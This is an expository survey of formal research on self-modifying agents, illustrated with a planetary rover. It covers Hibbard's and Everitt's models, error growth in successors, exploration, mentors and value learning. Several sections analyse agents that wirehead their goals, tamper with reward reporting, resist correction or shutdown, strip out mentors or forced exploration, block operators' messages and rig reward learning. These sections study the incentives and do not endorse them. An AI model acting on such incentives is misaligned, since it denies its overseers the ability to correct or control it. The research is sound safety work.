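Because of Löb's theorem, a rover that had to prove its successor would act well could not approve its equal. In another line of work, agents already know the expected utility of every policy they could hand over to, so they can judge any rewrite without proving anything. The question is whether such an agent would ever make a harmful rewrite.

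### Hibbard's proposition

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) began with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He proposed that an agent should score the world as its model describes it, instead of scoring its observations, much as a person can care about a dog that is out of sight. An agent with this kind of goal usually has a reason to keep looking. In one of Hibbard's test worlds, a switch takes a new random value every fourth step, and the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last action matches the switch. An agent that watches the switch is right 87.5% of the time, while one that uses a delusion box can no longer see the switch and is right half the time.

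But the agent might rewrite its utility function first and use the box afterwards. To study this, Hibbard gave each policy a second output. A *self-modifying policy function* takes the history h and returns both an action and the policy function that will choose next:

π(h) = ⟨a, π′⟩.

The value of a policy function π after history h is v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha), where the last term is averaged over the observations that could follow action a. Hibbard's agent, π*, picks the action and next policy function with the highest value, and it keeps π* whenever that is among the best options.

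Hibbard's Proposition 4 is that this agent never replaces itself. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that after some history, handing over to a different policy function π′ is worth strictly more than keeping π*.
2. Then there is at least one possible next observation after which π′ is worth strictly more than π*.
3. Both have the same utility so far, so the action and next policy that π′ picks at that point must be worth more than those that π* picks.
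4. This is impossible, because π* always picks the pair with the highest value.

The proof assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor change the agent's code. The second assumption rules out offers like the Simpleton Gambit, which reward an agent for what it turns itself into.

The proposition seems to imply that the agent would also refuse to improve its model of the world. Suppose a rover on its last day gives the new path a 40% chance of yielding 10 samples. If it edited its code to raise that figure to 90%, its successor would take the new path, which the rover currently expects to yield 4 samples, compared with 5 on the old path. The rover therefore rejects the edit, even if 90% is closer to the truth.

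Hibbard replies that an agent cannot assess a better model by looking forward, because it would have to use its old model. The agent improves its model by looking back at its history, which the framework already lets it do. If an orbiter's photograph shows that the new path is good, the rover raises its estimate of the probability that the path is good, without rewriting itself.

### Three ways to judge an edit

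Everitt and colleagues noted that Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. Hibbard assumed that the agent never modifies itself without a strict gain, so his result does not cover an agent that breaks ties at random. Everitt and colleagues wanted to know when *every* optimal policy is safe.

In this model, too, each action includes the choice of the next policy. The agent picks that policy by its name, which could be a computer program. Not every policy can have a name, because each new name adds a possible action, which makes more policies possible.

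In a second version, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next policy is whichever one is best for that function. This allows much the same changes, since any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

The agent can make any edit to itself at any step. Real agents can do less, but Everitt and colleagues reason that if an agent with every edit available avoids the harmful ones, a less capable agent will have even fewer chances to make them.

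Whether it avoids them depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Let h′ be the history after the action and the observation that follows. The agent currently has the utility function u_now and the policy π, and its action installs u_next or π_next.

| Agent | Value it gives an action | Goal that scores the future | Policy it expects to act later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_next(h′) + γV(π, h′)] | Whichever goal it has by then | The present one |
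| Ignorant | E[u_now(h′) + γV(π, h′)] | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | E[u_now(h′) + γV(π_next, h′)] | The present one | The one it installs |

The chess agent that can set its own utility to the maximum shows the difference. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and it earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing well. If it makes the edit, then from the next move on it has no reason to prefer one move to another, and it earns 0.1 per step as measured by its original goal.

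| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

By the original goal, the edit is worth 1.4 whichever agent makes it. Only the realistic agent calculates this correctly.

The hedonistic agent compares 5 points under its old goal with 10 under its new one. Theorem 14 generalises this to every hedonistic agent. Installing a utility that always equals 1 is optimal after any history, because it scores 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could score. Correctly predicting its later behaviour would not help, because the new goal would still give the maximum score to whatever the agent did. Everitt and colleagues worry most that such an agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop. Alternatively,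 it might not care whether anyone switches it off.

The ignorant agent expects to go on playing good chess after the edit. Under Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in a single edit have the same value for such an agent, so it may or may not make the edit. An ignorant rover might likewise drive into a rock and damage its computer, because it would count the lost time but not the bad driving afterwards. Agents whose designers treat them as separate from the world are typically ignorant in this sense.

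The realistic agent won't change its goal, but if that goal is to receive a high reward, it may still cheat at chess by tampering with the program that reports who won. This is the delusion box problem again, and Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not cover it.

### Why a realistic agent's successors choose well

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal. Let Q₁(h, a) be the value of action a after history h, according to the first agent's goal and beliefs. Then for every later policy π_t and every history h that the agent's own choices could lead to,

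Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Each successor's choice is worth exactly as much, by the first agent's standards, as the choice the first agent would have made in its place. The proof moves forward one step at a time:

1. The first policy makes the best first choice, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at step t also makes the best choice by the original goal. That choice includes the policy for step t + 1.
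3. Suppose the new policy would choose badly after some observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so this lowers the expected utility of installing it.
4. Handing over to π₁ would have been better, since π₁ chooses at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one.
5. The policy at step t therefore did not make the best choice, which contradicts step 2. So the new policy must choose well after every observation, and the argument can start again from there.

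Suppose a rover can either keep its present policy or install one that differs only in wasting a day after a dust storm. A wasted day loses 5 samples, and a storm has a 1% chance of arriving tomorrow. The second policy collects 0.05 fewer samples on average, before discounting, so a perfect realistic agent will not install it.

The agent can still change itself in other ways. It may install faster code that makes equally good choices. It may also install a policy that would act badly after a history that can't occur. If the rover and its successors would never enter a certain canyon, it makes no difference to them how a successor would drive there.

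Everitt and colleagues did not need to penalize self-modification in the utility function. A penalty could even do harm, because it would be hard to write one that doesn't also discourage useful modifications. But the theorem shows only that the agent will preserve its original goal. That goal may be wrong, and preserving it can lead the agent to resist correction or to install successors that neither explore nor revise their goals.

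### A record that costs nothing

In this model a policy is a function of the entire history, so every successor receives a complete and accurate record of what its predecessors did and saw. The first agent doesn't have to store the record, summarise it or make sure it survives.

Step 4 of the proof depends on the first policy receiving all the observations, because it does not always choose well without them. A rover that inherits a blank record might repeat a failed trial even if it runs the same policy as its predecessor.

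The agent can still install a successor that ignores the record, but it has no reason to when the record is useful and using it has no downside.

Everitt and colleagues also show that any self-modifying policy has the same value, by the original goal, as some ordinary policy that cannot modify itself. The ordinary policy takes the actions that the series of successors would have taken. So a lineage of realistic agents can achieve as much value as one agent that never changes, but no more. The first agent already has unlimited time to think, which removes one of the main reasons to build a successor. Knowledge transfer becomes a problem again only if records require resources or if successors can do calculations that their predecessors cannot.

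### Small errors of choice

A difference of 0.05 samples is enough for a perfect agent to reject the successor that wastes a day after a dust storm, but a slightly careless agent might not notice it. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak use the same model to work out how much harm such carelessness can do.

They call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best available choice. Utility is between 0 and 1 per step, so an agent can lose at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose an agent is an ε-optimizer at the first step. Their Theorem 7 is that its expected loss at step t, counted from that step onwards, can be as large as

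min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Errors can grow over time because later losses are discounted. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the first step. The first agent's total error is at most ε, so δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss can be 0.01 at the first step. A successor that takes over at the second step can lose 0.0111, because its predecessor discounts that loss to 0.01, and one that takes over at the third can lose 0.0123. The limit grows by a ninth at each step and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67.

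Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to this limit, in which each policy in a long series hands over to the next. Suppose each policy controls a rover for a day, and a day's work has a utility of 1. The first 66 policies work, and all the later ones leave the rover standing still. Discounted to the first day, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the allowed error. On day 67, the loss is the full 10.

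A careless predecessor could give up learning in the same way. The first rover may rate a successor that will erase its log on day 67 almost as highly as one that will keep it.

Greater accuracy delays the collapse but does not prevent it. An agent with a tenth of the error, ε = 0.001, can reach the maximum loss by step 89 instead of step 67. Greater patience delays the collapse much longer. With γ = 0.99 and the original error, ε = 0.01, the agent cannot reach the maximum loss before step 918.

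Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really value utility at step 67 only a thousandth as much as utility now, they lose very little. But they have a serious problem if they care about the later steps and used discounting only because planning far ahead is too difficult.

The limit also applies only to the average loss. Suppose an observation has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing after the first step, and the right response to it brings a utility of 1 at every later step. A successor that responds wrongly loses 9, as counted from the first step. The average loss is only 0.009, so a predecessor with ε = 0.01 might accept this successor. (The paper attaches the wrong response to the common observation, but the numbers work only for the rare one.)

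Setting ε to zero gives Theorem 16 again, with a much shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem then holds only "almost surely", meaning exceptions have probability zero. This makes no difference here, because the definitions in both papers give every possible observation a positive probability.

Tětek and colleagues contrast these agents with ε-optimizers that cannot modify themselves, whose losses do not grow. This contrast depends on how one defines the second group. A fixed policy could also be "work for 66 days, then stand still", with the same loss of 0.0096 at the start. They rule this out by requiring an unmodified agent to stay within ε of the best choice in every situation it could reach. A self-modifying agent meets this requirement at the start, but nothing makes its successors meet it.

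If the original policy meets that standard throughout, keeping a copy would help. Tětek and colleagues show that restoring it never loses more than ε, and it could gain far more. The success-story algorithm also keeps old copies, but it decides when to restore them by measuring reward, so it would detect no problem during the first 66 days of the rover example.

### Errors of knowledge

An agent can also choose perfectly but rely on slightly wrong information. Tětek and colleagues consider agents with the wrong goal, beliefs or discount factor. None of these errors causes losses that grow from step to step.

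The limit for a wrong goal is the simplest. If the agent misjudges the utility of each step by up to ε, it misjudges a whole future by up to ε/(1 − γ). It may overrate the option it takes by that much and underrate the option it rejects by as much, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ).

For a wrong belief, ε is the largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. These errors add up as the agent looks further ahead. With ε = 0.01, its forecast can be out by about 10 percentage points after ten steps and 63 after a hundred. Discounting reduces the weight of the distant forecasts, and the total loss is at most

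2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The table compares the limits for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

| Error | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε short of the best | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Goal wrong by up to ε | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The three values of ε measure different things, so the sizes in the first column are not directly comparable. The first ε is a loss of total utility, the second is an error in the utility of one step, and the third is an error in a probability.

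An agent that chooses perfectly passes on its errors of knowledge unchanged, so they do not grow. It is an ideal realistic agent by its own slightly wrong standards, so by Theorem 16 it will install only successors that choose perfectly by those same standards. The successor at step 67 is therefore wrong by the same amount as the first agent. This is not guaranteed for an agent that chooses carelessly, because it may install a successor that is worse than itself even by its own standards.

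A loss that does not grow may still be large. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose a utility of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. The agent values these options at about 5.2 and 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the right discount factor, they are worth about 6.8 and 93.2. In the worst case for these two discount factors, the agent loses about 87 out of a possible 100, whether or not it can modify itself.

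If an agent has all four kinds of error at once, its loss is at most the sum of the limits for each kind, and any error of choice makes that sum grow with time.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These figures are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues stress that agents need not perform so poorly. They studied worst cases to find out whether anyone could guarantee good behaviour. In the rover example, the worst case requires the first rover to choose a series of successors that work perfectly for 66 days and then stop, and nobody to correct the later ones.

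They also examined random errors of knowledge. If the agent overrates or underrates each outcome by ε at random, it can lose an average of ε/(2(1 − γ)) in a suitably chosen environment. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.05, a quarter of the worst case. For random errors of belief, the average loss is about 0.11, compared with 1.65 in the worst case. They give no such average for errors of choice, the only errors that grow. They suspect that many realistic models would also show exponential growth over long periods, but say this needs checking.

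It is also unclear whether an agent would modify itself less if it knew how careless it was. In Neth's example, Ann declined to look at a coin because she knew she might draw the wrong conclusion. A rover might similarly decline to install a successor because it knew it was bad at judging them. Tětek and colleagues are not sure that knowing this would help, because the agent would be equally careless when reasoning about its own carelessness.

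### Agents that predict their own behaviour

All these results assume that the agent knows what each edit will do. In the model, an edit names the next policy, but a real rover about to hit a rock has to work out how the damage would change its driving. Everitt and colleagues list solving this problem as an important next step and suggest that agents should learn the effects of modifying themselves.

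An agent could begin by learning to predict its own actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), describe a version of AIXI, called Self-AIXI, that does this. AIXI plans every future choice on the assumption that it will choose the best action each time. Self-AIXI plans only its next action and *predicts* the rest. It considers many policies that it might be following and gives each one a weight. After each of its own actions, it raises the weights of the policies that made that action likely:

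new weight of π = old weight × π(a | h)/ζ(a | h),

where π(a | h) is the probability that policy π would take action a after history h, and ζ(a | h) is the average of these probabilities over all the policies, using the old weights.

Suppose a rover has found that the new path is good. It gives equal weight to two policies, one that always acts on such a result and one that does so only 10% of the time. If it then takes the new path, the weight of the first policy rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1/0.55, or about 0.91.

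These predictions affect whether exploring is worthwhile. Let w be the probability that the rover will act on a test result tomorrow rather than take the old path regardless. A result the rover ignores is as useless as one it never receives, so in the two-day problem the rover should test only if w is above one half, the same threshold as for a record that might get lost.

Each time Self-AIXI chooses an action, it does at least as well as its own prediction. It then learns from that choice, so its later predictions include any improvement. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. They also compared simplified versions of the two agents in five environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two.

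One condition is that the policies the agent considers must include the one it is actually following. Another concerns the gap between the agent's predicted future and the best possible future. This gap must not be much larger after actions the agent does not take than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues expect the second condition to hold in all but exotic cases, but they have not proved it.

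A rover that wrongly expects to ignore its test results shows why the second condition matters. With no fixed last day and γ = 0.9, testing is worth 49 + 18w samples in total and staying on the old path is worth 50. If w is below 1/18, the rover never runs the test, so it never sees itself act on a result and its prediction never improves. At w = 0, its predicted future falls 20 samples short of the best possible after a test and 17 short after a day on the old path. The ratio of these shortfalls is about 1.18, but the proof requires it to be below 1/γ, or about 1.11.

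Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and make the agent part of the world it predicts. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" that includes the agent's own policy and its surroundings. The agent's actions can then give it evidence about other things, especially agents similar to itself.

Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will refuse, but one that treats it as evidence of what its copy will do can cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues focus on groups of agents that learn at the same time, but a rover could also use its own behaviour to predict a successor of the same design.

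Their agents' predictions become accurate over time if the true universe is among the hypotheses they started with. This is hard to arrange because the true universe contains the agents. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list of hypotheses changes the second agent's predictions and may change its policy. The new policy may be missing from the first agent's list, and adding it there may change the first agent's policy in turn. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some predictor avoids this loop and can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

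Neither kind of self-prediction fully solves the problem of unknown edits. Catt and colleagues mention self-modifying agents only as related work, and their convergence proof does not cover an agent that can rewrite itself. A self-predicting rover might learn from many small jolts how they affect its driving. But it cannot learn from experience what a rock would do to its computer, because after the first crash the damaged computer would have to do the learning. A rover that builds a separate successor can do better, because it can watch the new machine on trial runs before handing over control.

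## 2011 to 2021: when an agent would stop its successors exploring or revising their goals

A realistic agent judges its edits by its present goal, so it installs only successors that choose well by its own standards. If those standards are wrong, the agent may have reason to keep its successors from discovering that they are wrong.

### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent follows the plan with the highest expected utility under its current probabilities, including the value of acting on what it may observe later. It explores only while it expects to gain at least as much utility from the information as it gives up by exploring.

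Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that can be described with a rover choosing between two paths. The old path yields a reward of 0.5 a day, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rockfall blocks the new path, which yields nothing unless it opens, then 1 a day forever. The rover assigns a probability of 1/2 to the new path never opening, 1/4 to it being open on day 0, and ever smaller probabilities to later opening days. The rover's discount factor is 0.9.

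If the rover never tries the new path, its discounted average is 0.5 a day. If it tries the path on day 0 and goes back to the old one for good after a failure, it expects

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so it should explore. Now suppose it tries on day 100 and finds the path still blocked. The chance that the path will ever open is down to 1 in 103. Another trial is worth at most 1/103 + (102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.455, so the rover never makes one. If the path opens on day 200, neither the rover nor any successor with the same record and beliefs will find out.

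This rover stops exploring because of what it has seen. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can stop an agent before it has seen anything. Suppose a rover on the old path considers two possible worlds. In one, the new path yields the maximum reward of 1 every day. In the other, leaving the old path even once ends all reward forever. The rover thinks the second is ten times as likely, so leaving is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09 a day, while staying is worth 0.5.

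A rover that stays on the old path would get the same results in both worlds, so even after a thousand days of experience the odds are still ten to one.

Leike and Hutter prove that a prior like this can be built around any computable policy. They mix an ordinary prior for AIXI with a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then never rewards it again. If that world has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior has the remaining ε/(1 + ε), departing is worth less than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. The rover's odds correspond to ε = 0.1.

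The policy can be very poor. In a task that rewards correct guesses of the next binary digit, such an agent could keep getting only a third right, while tossing a coin would get half. It learns accurately what its own policy earns, but not what it could earn by acting differently. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem in this task, because later punishment cannot deter it.

Leike and Hutter would like to dismiss these priors as unnatural, but the tests of naturalness they consider either fail or depend on another arbitrary choice. They trace the problem to discounting, which leaves an agent too little time to explore before it has to start earning reward. The agent's early choices rely on its prior, and without exploration it keeps the prior's mistakes.

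### Forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to make the agent sometimes act at random, whatever it believes, but the agent will regard this as a defect.

Suppose an agent has a 0.05 chance at each step of randomly taking an action it considers 0.1 worse than its best one, even after allowing for what the action might reveal. It expects to lose 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so it expects to lose 0.5 in total. It would avoid this loss by removing the random actions. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, it can do so the first time it acts on its own judgement, which has a 95% chance of being the first step.

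The agent's designers may disagree. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the agent is wrong and the other action is really 0.4 better at every step, which a single trial would reveal. In that case, forced exploration finds the better action after about 20 steps and brings an average total gain of about 34. Weighted by the 10% chance, the gain is 3.4, compared with an expected loss of 0.45 in the cases where the agent was right, so the designers want to keep the random actions. The agent gives almost no weight to the possibility that the other action is 0.4 better, since otherwise it would have tried that action without being forced.

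Schmidhuber's self-modifying learners had no way to remove their minimum probabilities, so they kept exploring.

### Thompson sampling

A less crude method is to let the agent's own uncertainty decide how much it explores. William Thompson proposed one for choosing between uncertain options in 1933, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended the guarantees for it to a very wide range of worlds. The agent repeats three steps:

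1. It picks one possible world at random, in proportion to its current probabilities.
2. It follows the policy that would be best in that world, for one effective horizon.
3. It updates its probabilities on what it saw and picks again.

At each pick, the rover that fears punishment has a 1 in 11 chance of acting as if the new path were safe. After 24 picks, there is about a 90% chance that it has tried the path and, if the path is good, found that out.

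Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's performance and the best possible from its current position shrinks to zero, provided the true world is one of its hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues explain informally that the true world never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps picking it and becomes familiar with the policy that is best there. A false world that predicts something better loses its probability once the agent picks it and tests the prediction.

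A realistic agent would often get rid of Thompson sampling, however. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines that can be recast as a rover's choice of paths. The old path yields 0.95 a day. Exactly one of 100 new paths yields 1 and the rest yield nothing, but the rover doesn't know which is the good one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rover does best to stay on the old path, because it could gain at most 0.05 a day by switching. But in each of the 100 possible worlds some new path is best, so a rover using Thompson sampling never picks the old one. It tries about 50 paths before it finds the right one. Even if it abandons each bad path after one day, its discounted average is only about 0.10. The rover expects that deleting Thompson sampling would raise this average to 0.95.

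In other cases the loss is tiny. Leike and colleagues show that if one of the agent's hypotheses is the weighted average of them all, and this hypothesis starts with nearly all the probability, an agent using Thompson sampling acts almost exactly like a Bayes-optimal one. The agent then gains little by deleting Thompson sampling, but it also gets little extra exploration from it. The rover that fears punishment most needs the extra exploration, yet it would want to delete Thompson sampling before its first pick.

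### Exploration with a mentor

That rover might also be right about the punishment. Leike and colleagues concede that their standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. An agent caught in a trap where its actions make no difference counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable world, and assume that the real world never offers near-maximum reward forever. They show that any event such an agent could cause will either happen or become impossible for it to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to cause its destruction, which they call being incapacitated.

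The proof depends on the agent trying every course of action over and over. Suppose it stopped trying one after 50 attempts. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 51st attempt would have brought the maximum reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so the guarantee rules out stopping. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

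The three researchers think it reasonable for an agent like AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an older system that its designers trust. Mentee usually takes the action it rates highest, but sometimes hands control to the mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, measured by the expected information gain about both the world and the mentor's policy.

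Suppose a rover gives the new path a 40% chance of being good, and thinks its mentor is equally likely to always take the old path or always take the new one. A day under the mentor's control will show which kind of mentor it has, a gain of 1 bit. If the mentor takes the new path, the day will also show whether that path is good, which adds 0.97 bits. The expected gain is 1 + 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.49 bits. If the mentor takes the old path, the rover has nothing more to learn from the mentor and stops handing over control.

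Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, as long as its effective horizon stays bounded, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing agents with the stronger guarantee. What it learns still depends on the mentor. The rover with the cautious mentor will match that mentor's results, but it may never discover a good new path unless it decides for itself that trying one is worthwhile.

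Mentee's designers did not let it rewrite itself. If it could, it might remove the mentor for the same reason that other agents remove random actions, because it would expect a loss from handing over control whenever the mentor seemed likely to choose worse than it would. This loss shrinks as the agent defers less, so the incentive to remove the mentor is strongest at the start, when the agent has most to learn.

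### Learning what to value

An agent may also need to learn its goal. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) warns that a machine does what its program specifies, which may differ from what its makers intended. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses the suggestion that machines should learn values as they develop, somewhat as children do.

Whether an agent welcomes such lessons depends on how its designers set them up. Everitt and colleagues, citing Soares, point out that if learning *replaces* the agent's initial utility function, a realistic agent will want to become one that does not learn. But an agent can instead be uncertain about a single goal that stays the same throughout. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in 2011. The online post *Value learners and wireheading* explains that it assigns probabilities to many utility functions and has rules for updating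 them on its history. It values an action a at

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the first sum covers the possible future histories h and the second covers the possible utility functions U. The agent scores each future by what it would then believe its goal to be.

Suppose a rover has ten days left, and each day it can collect five samples or take five photographs. A message is about to arrive in which its operators will ask for either samples (60% chance) or photographs (40% chance). The rover can read the message or block it. One version currently wants samples but will adopt whatever goal the message contains. The other wants to provide whatever the operators need, and treats the message as reliable evidence of what they need.

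| Rover | Value of reading the message | Value of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal is samples until the message replaces it | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 | 50 |
| It is uncertain what the operators need | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 50 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |

The first rover would give up as many as 20 samples to block the message, because it places no value on photographs. The second rover would wait nearly four days to read it. It treats the operators' needs as an unknown fact, like tomorrow's weather, so Good's theorem applies.

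London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a related theorem. Under broad conditions, an agent that is unsure of its own values can expect a strict gain from refining them before it acts.

An agent that is uncertain about its goal stays open to correction only while learning more about the goal is worth the delay. If the second rover were 95% sure that its operators wanted samples, reading the message would raise its expected total only from 47.5 to 50, so it would not wait even one day. A Bayesian agent stops exploring for the same reason. The designers also have to specify what counts as evidence about the goal, and an agent with a bad rule for this may become confident of the wrong goal.

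### Steering the lesson

An agent that can influence what it is taught may prefer an easy goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may push the learning in one direction, refuse to learn, or "learn" something it already knows. It may even choose a plan that is worse than another by every reward function it might learn.

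A rover can make that last mistake. Suppose it has ten days, and each day it can now collect five samples or take eight photographs. It will adopt the goal named by the first operator it asks. The nearby operator has a 90% chance of naming samples, and another operator, three days' drive away, has a 90% chance of naming photographs. If the rover asks neither, it gives each goal a weight of one half.

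| Plan | Expected samples | Expected photographs | Rover's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the nearby operator | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Drive to the other operator | 3.5 | 50.4 | 53.9 |
| Ask nobody, collect samples for one day and take photographs for nine | 5 | 72 | 38.5 |

The rover drives for three days to get the answer that leads to a higher score. The last plan would have produced more samples and more photographs, but it scores lower because the rover gives each total half weight. Once the other operator names a goal, the rover gives full weight to what it produces after that.

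Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot steer it toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Roughly, this means that the agent's actions cannot change the probability it expects to end up giving to each reward function. The rover's process is riggable because driving to the other operator raises the expected probability of the reward function for photographs from 10% to 90%.

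A process is *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the world. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h is

Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

summed over the possible worlds μ. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about which world it is in, but the connection between each world and its reward function is fixed. A rover that learned in this way would treat an operator's answer as evidence. If the distant operator names photographs 90% of the time regardless of what the mission needs, the answer tells the rover nothing and the drive is a waste of three days.

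Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. An unriggable process is also uninfluenceable if the set of possible worlds is large enough. To see why the size of the set matters, suppose a sealed envelope contains the result of a fair coin toss, where heads means samples and tails means photographs. Before opening it, the rover may swap the two meanings. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the rover swaps them, so it cannot rig the process. But if the only possible worlds are "heads" and "tails", swapping changes which goal the rover gets in each world, so it influences the process.

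Armstrong had already identified the motive to select one's own values in 2015, and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

### Shielding beliefs from goals

Designers may also want to protect the agent's beliefs from its goals. Demski argues that learning to predict is easier to organise than learning to act. When a prediction is wrong, the agent can see directly how to correct the next one. After an action, it sees only what that action led to, so it needs a model to estimate whether another would have been better. Many designs therefore have one part that forms beliefs and another that uses them to choose actions. If the second part could alter the first, it might change the beliefs to make its choices look better than they are.

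The usual answer is to shield an agent's beliefs from the influence of its goal, but Demski suspects that such an agent would not tile, meaning that it might not want successors like itself. The part that forms beliefs aims at accuracy and the rest aims at utility, so an agent free to redesign itself for utility alone might remove the shield. The shield also creates a practical problem for an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent has to concentrate on predicting what matters to its goal, so the goal has to influence its beliefs to some extent.

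One reader replied that he himself wanted accurate beliefs, and that he saw his belief-forming system as a tool, like a pocket calculator, that doesn't need to share his goals. This is a good answer for a realistic agent, which expects false beliefs to lead to worse decisions. It is weaker for an agent that judges its success by the estimates of its own belief-forming part, because raising those estimates would count as success.

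Another reader objected that a predictor merely follows a procedure that tends to produce accuracy and does not *seek* it. Demski agreed that talk of two competing agents had been too dramatic, but he still thought the procedure needed protection from the agent that relies on it.

The shield may not have to be complete. Demski suggests that people manage with a partial one, which lets their wishes bias their beliefs but not dictate them. He also points out that a planner could not reliably fool a logical inductor it used, as long as nobody corrupted the inductor's hardware or inputs. The inductor's predictions would take the planner's intentions into account.

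Another reply questioned whether the division is necessary, because some learning methods adjust an agent's policy directly from the rewards that follow its actions, giving less credit to actions further in the past. Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample, though he thought such methods might work only in worlds where similar situations recur.

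## 2024: successors built not to act on some of what they learn

An agent could keep its successor ignorant by blocking a message, or it could let the successor read the message but build it to act the same way whatever the message contains. The second option would restrain a successor with different preferences, such as Carrillo and Mariotti's impatient consumer. But a predecessor may also want to build a successor this way when they share exactly the same goal, if someone else can predict what the successor will do.

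*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gave the standard example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, the agent loses $100 by paying and gets nothing in return.

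An agent that acts on its latest beliefs refuses to pay once it sees that it lost. If it hears about the game before the toss, it can foresee this refusal, so it does better to build a successor that will pay even after seeing the loss. Hibbard's proof that an agent never replaces itself does not apply here because the proof assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's code.

Such a rewrite works only for coin tosses whose results the agent has not yet learned. A rover that rewrites itself on Monday will pay if it loses Tuesday's toss. It already knows it lost Sunday's toss, so it has no reason to build a successor that pays for that one. In Nesov's version, the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, when it is too late for a rewrite. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that rewriting is itself risky, which is a reason to build the first agent so that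 it never needs to rewrite itself.

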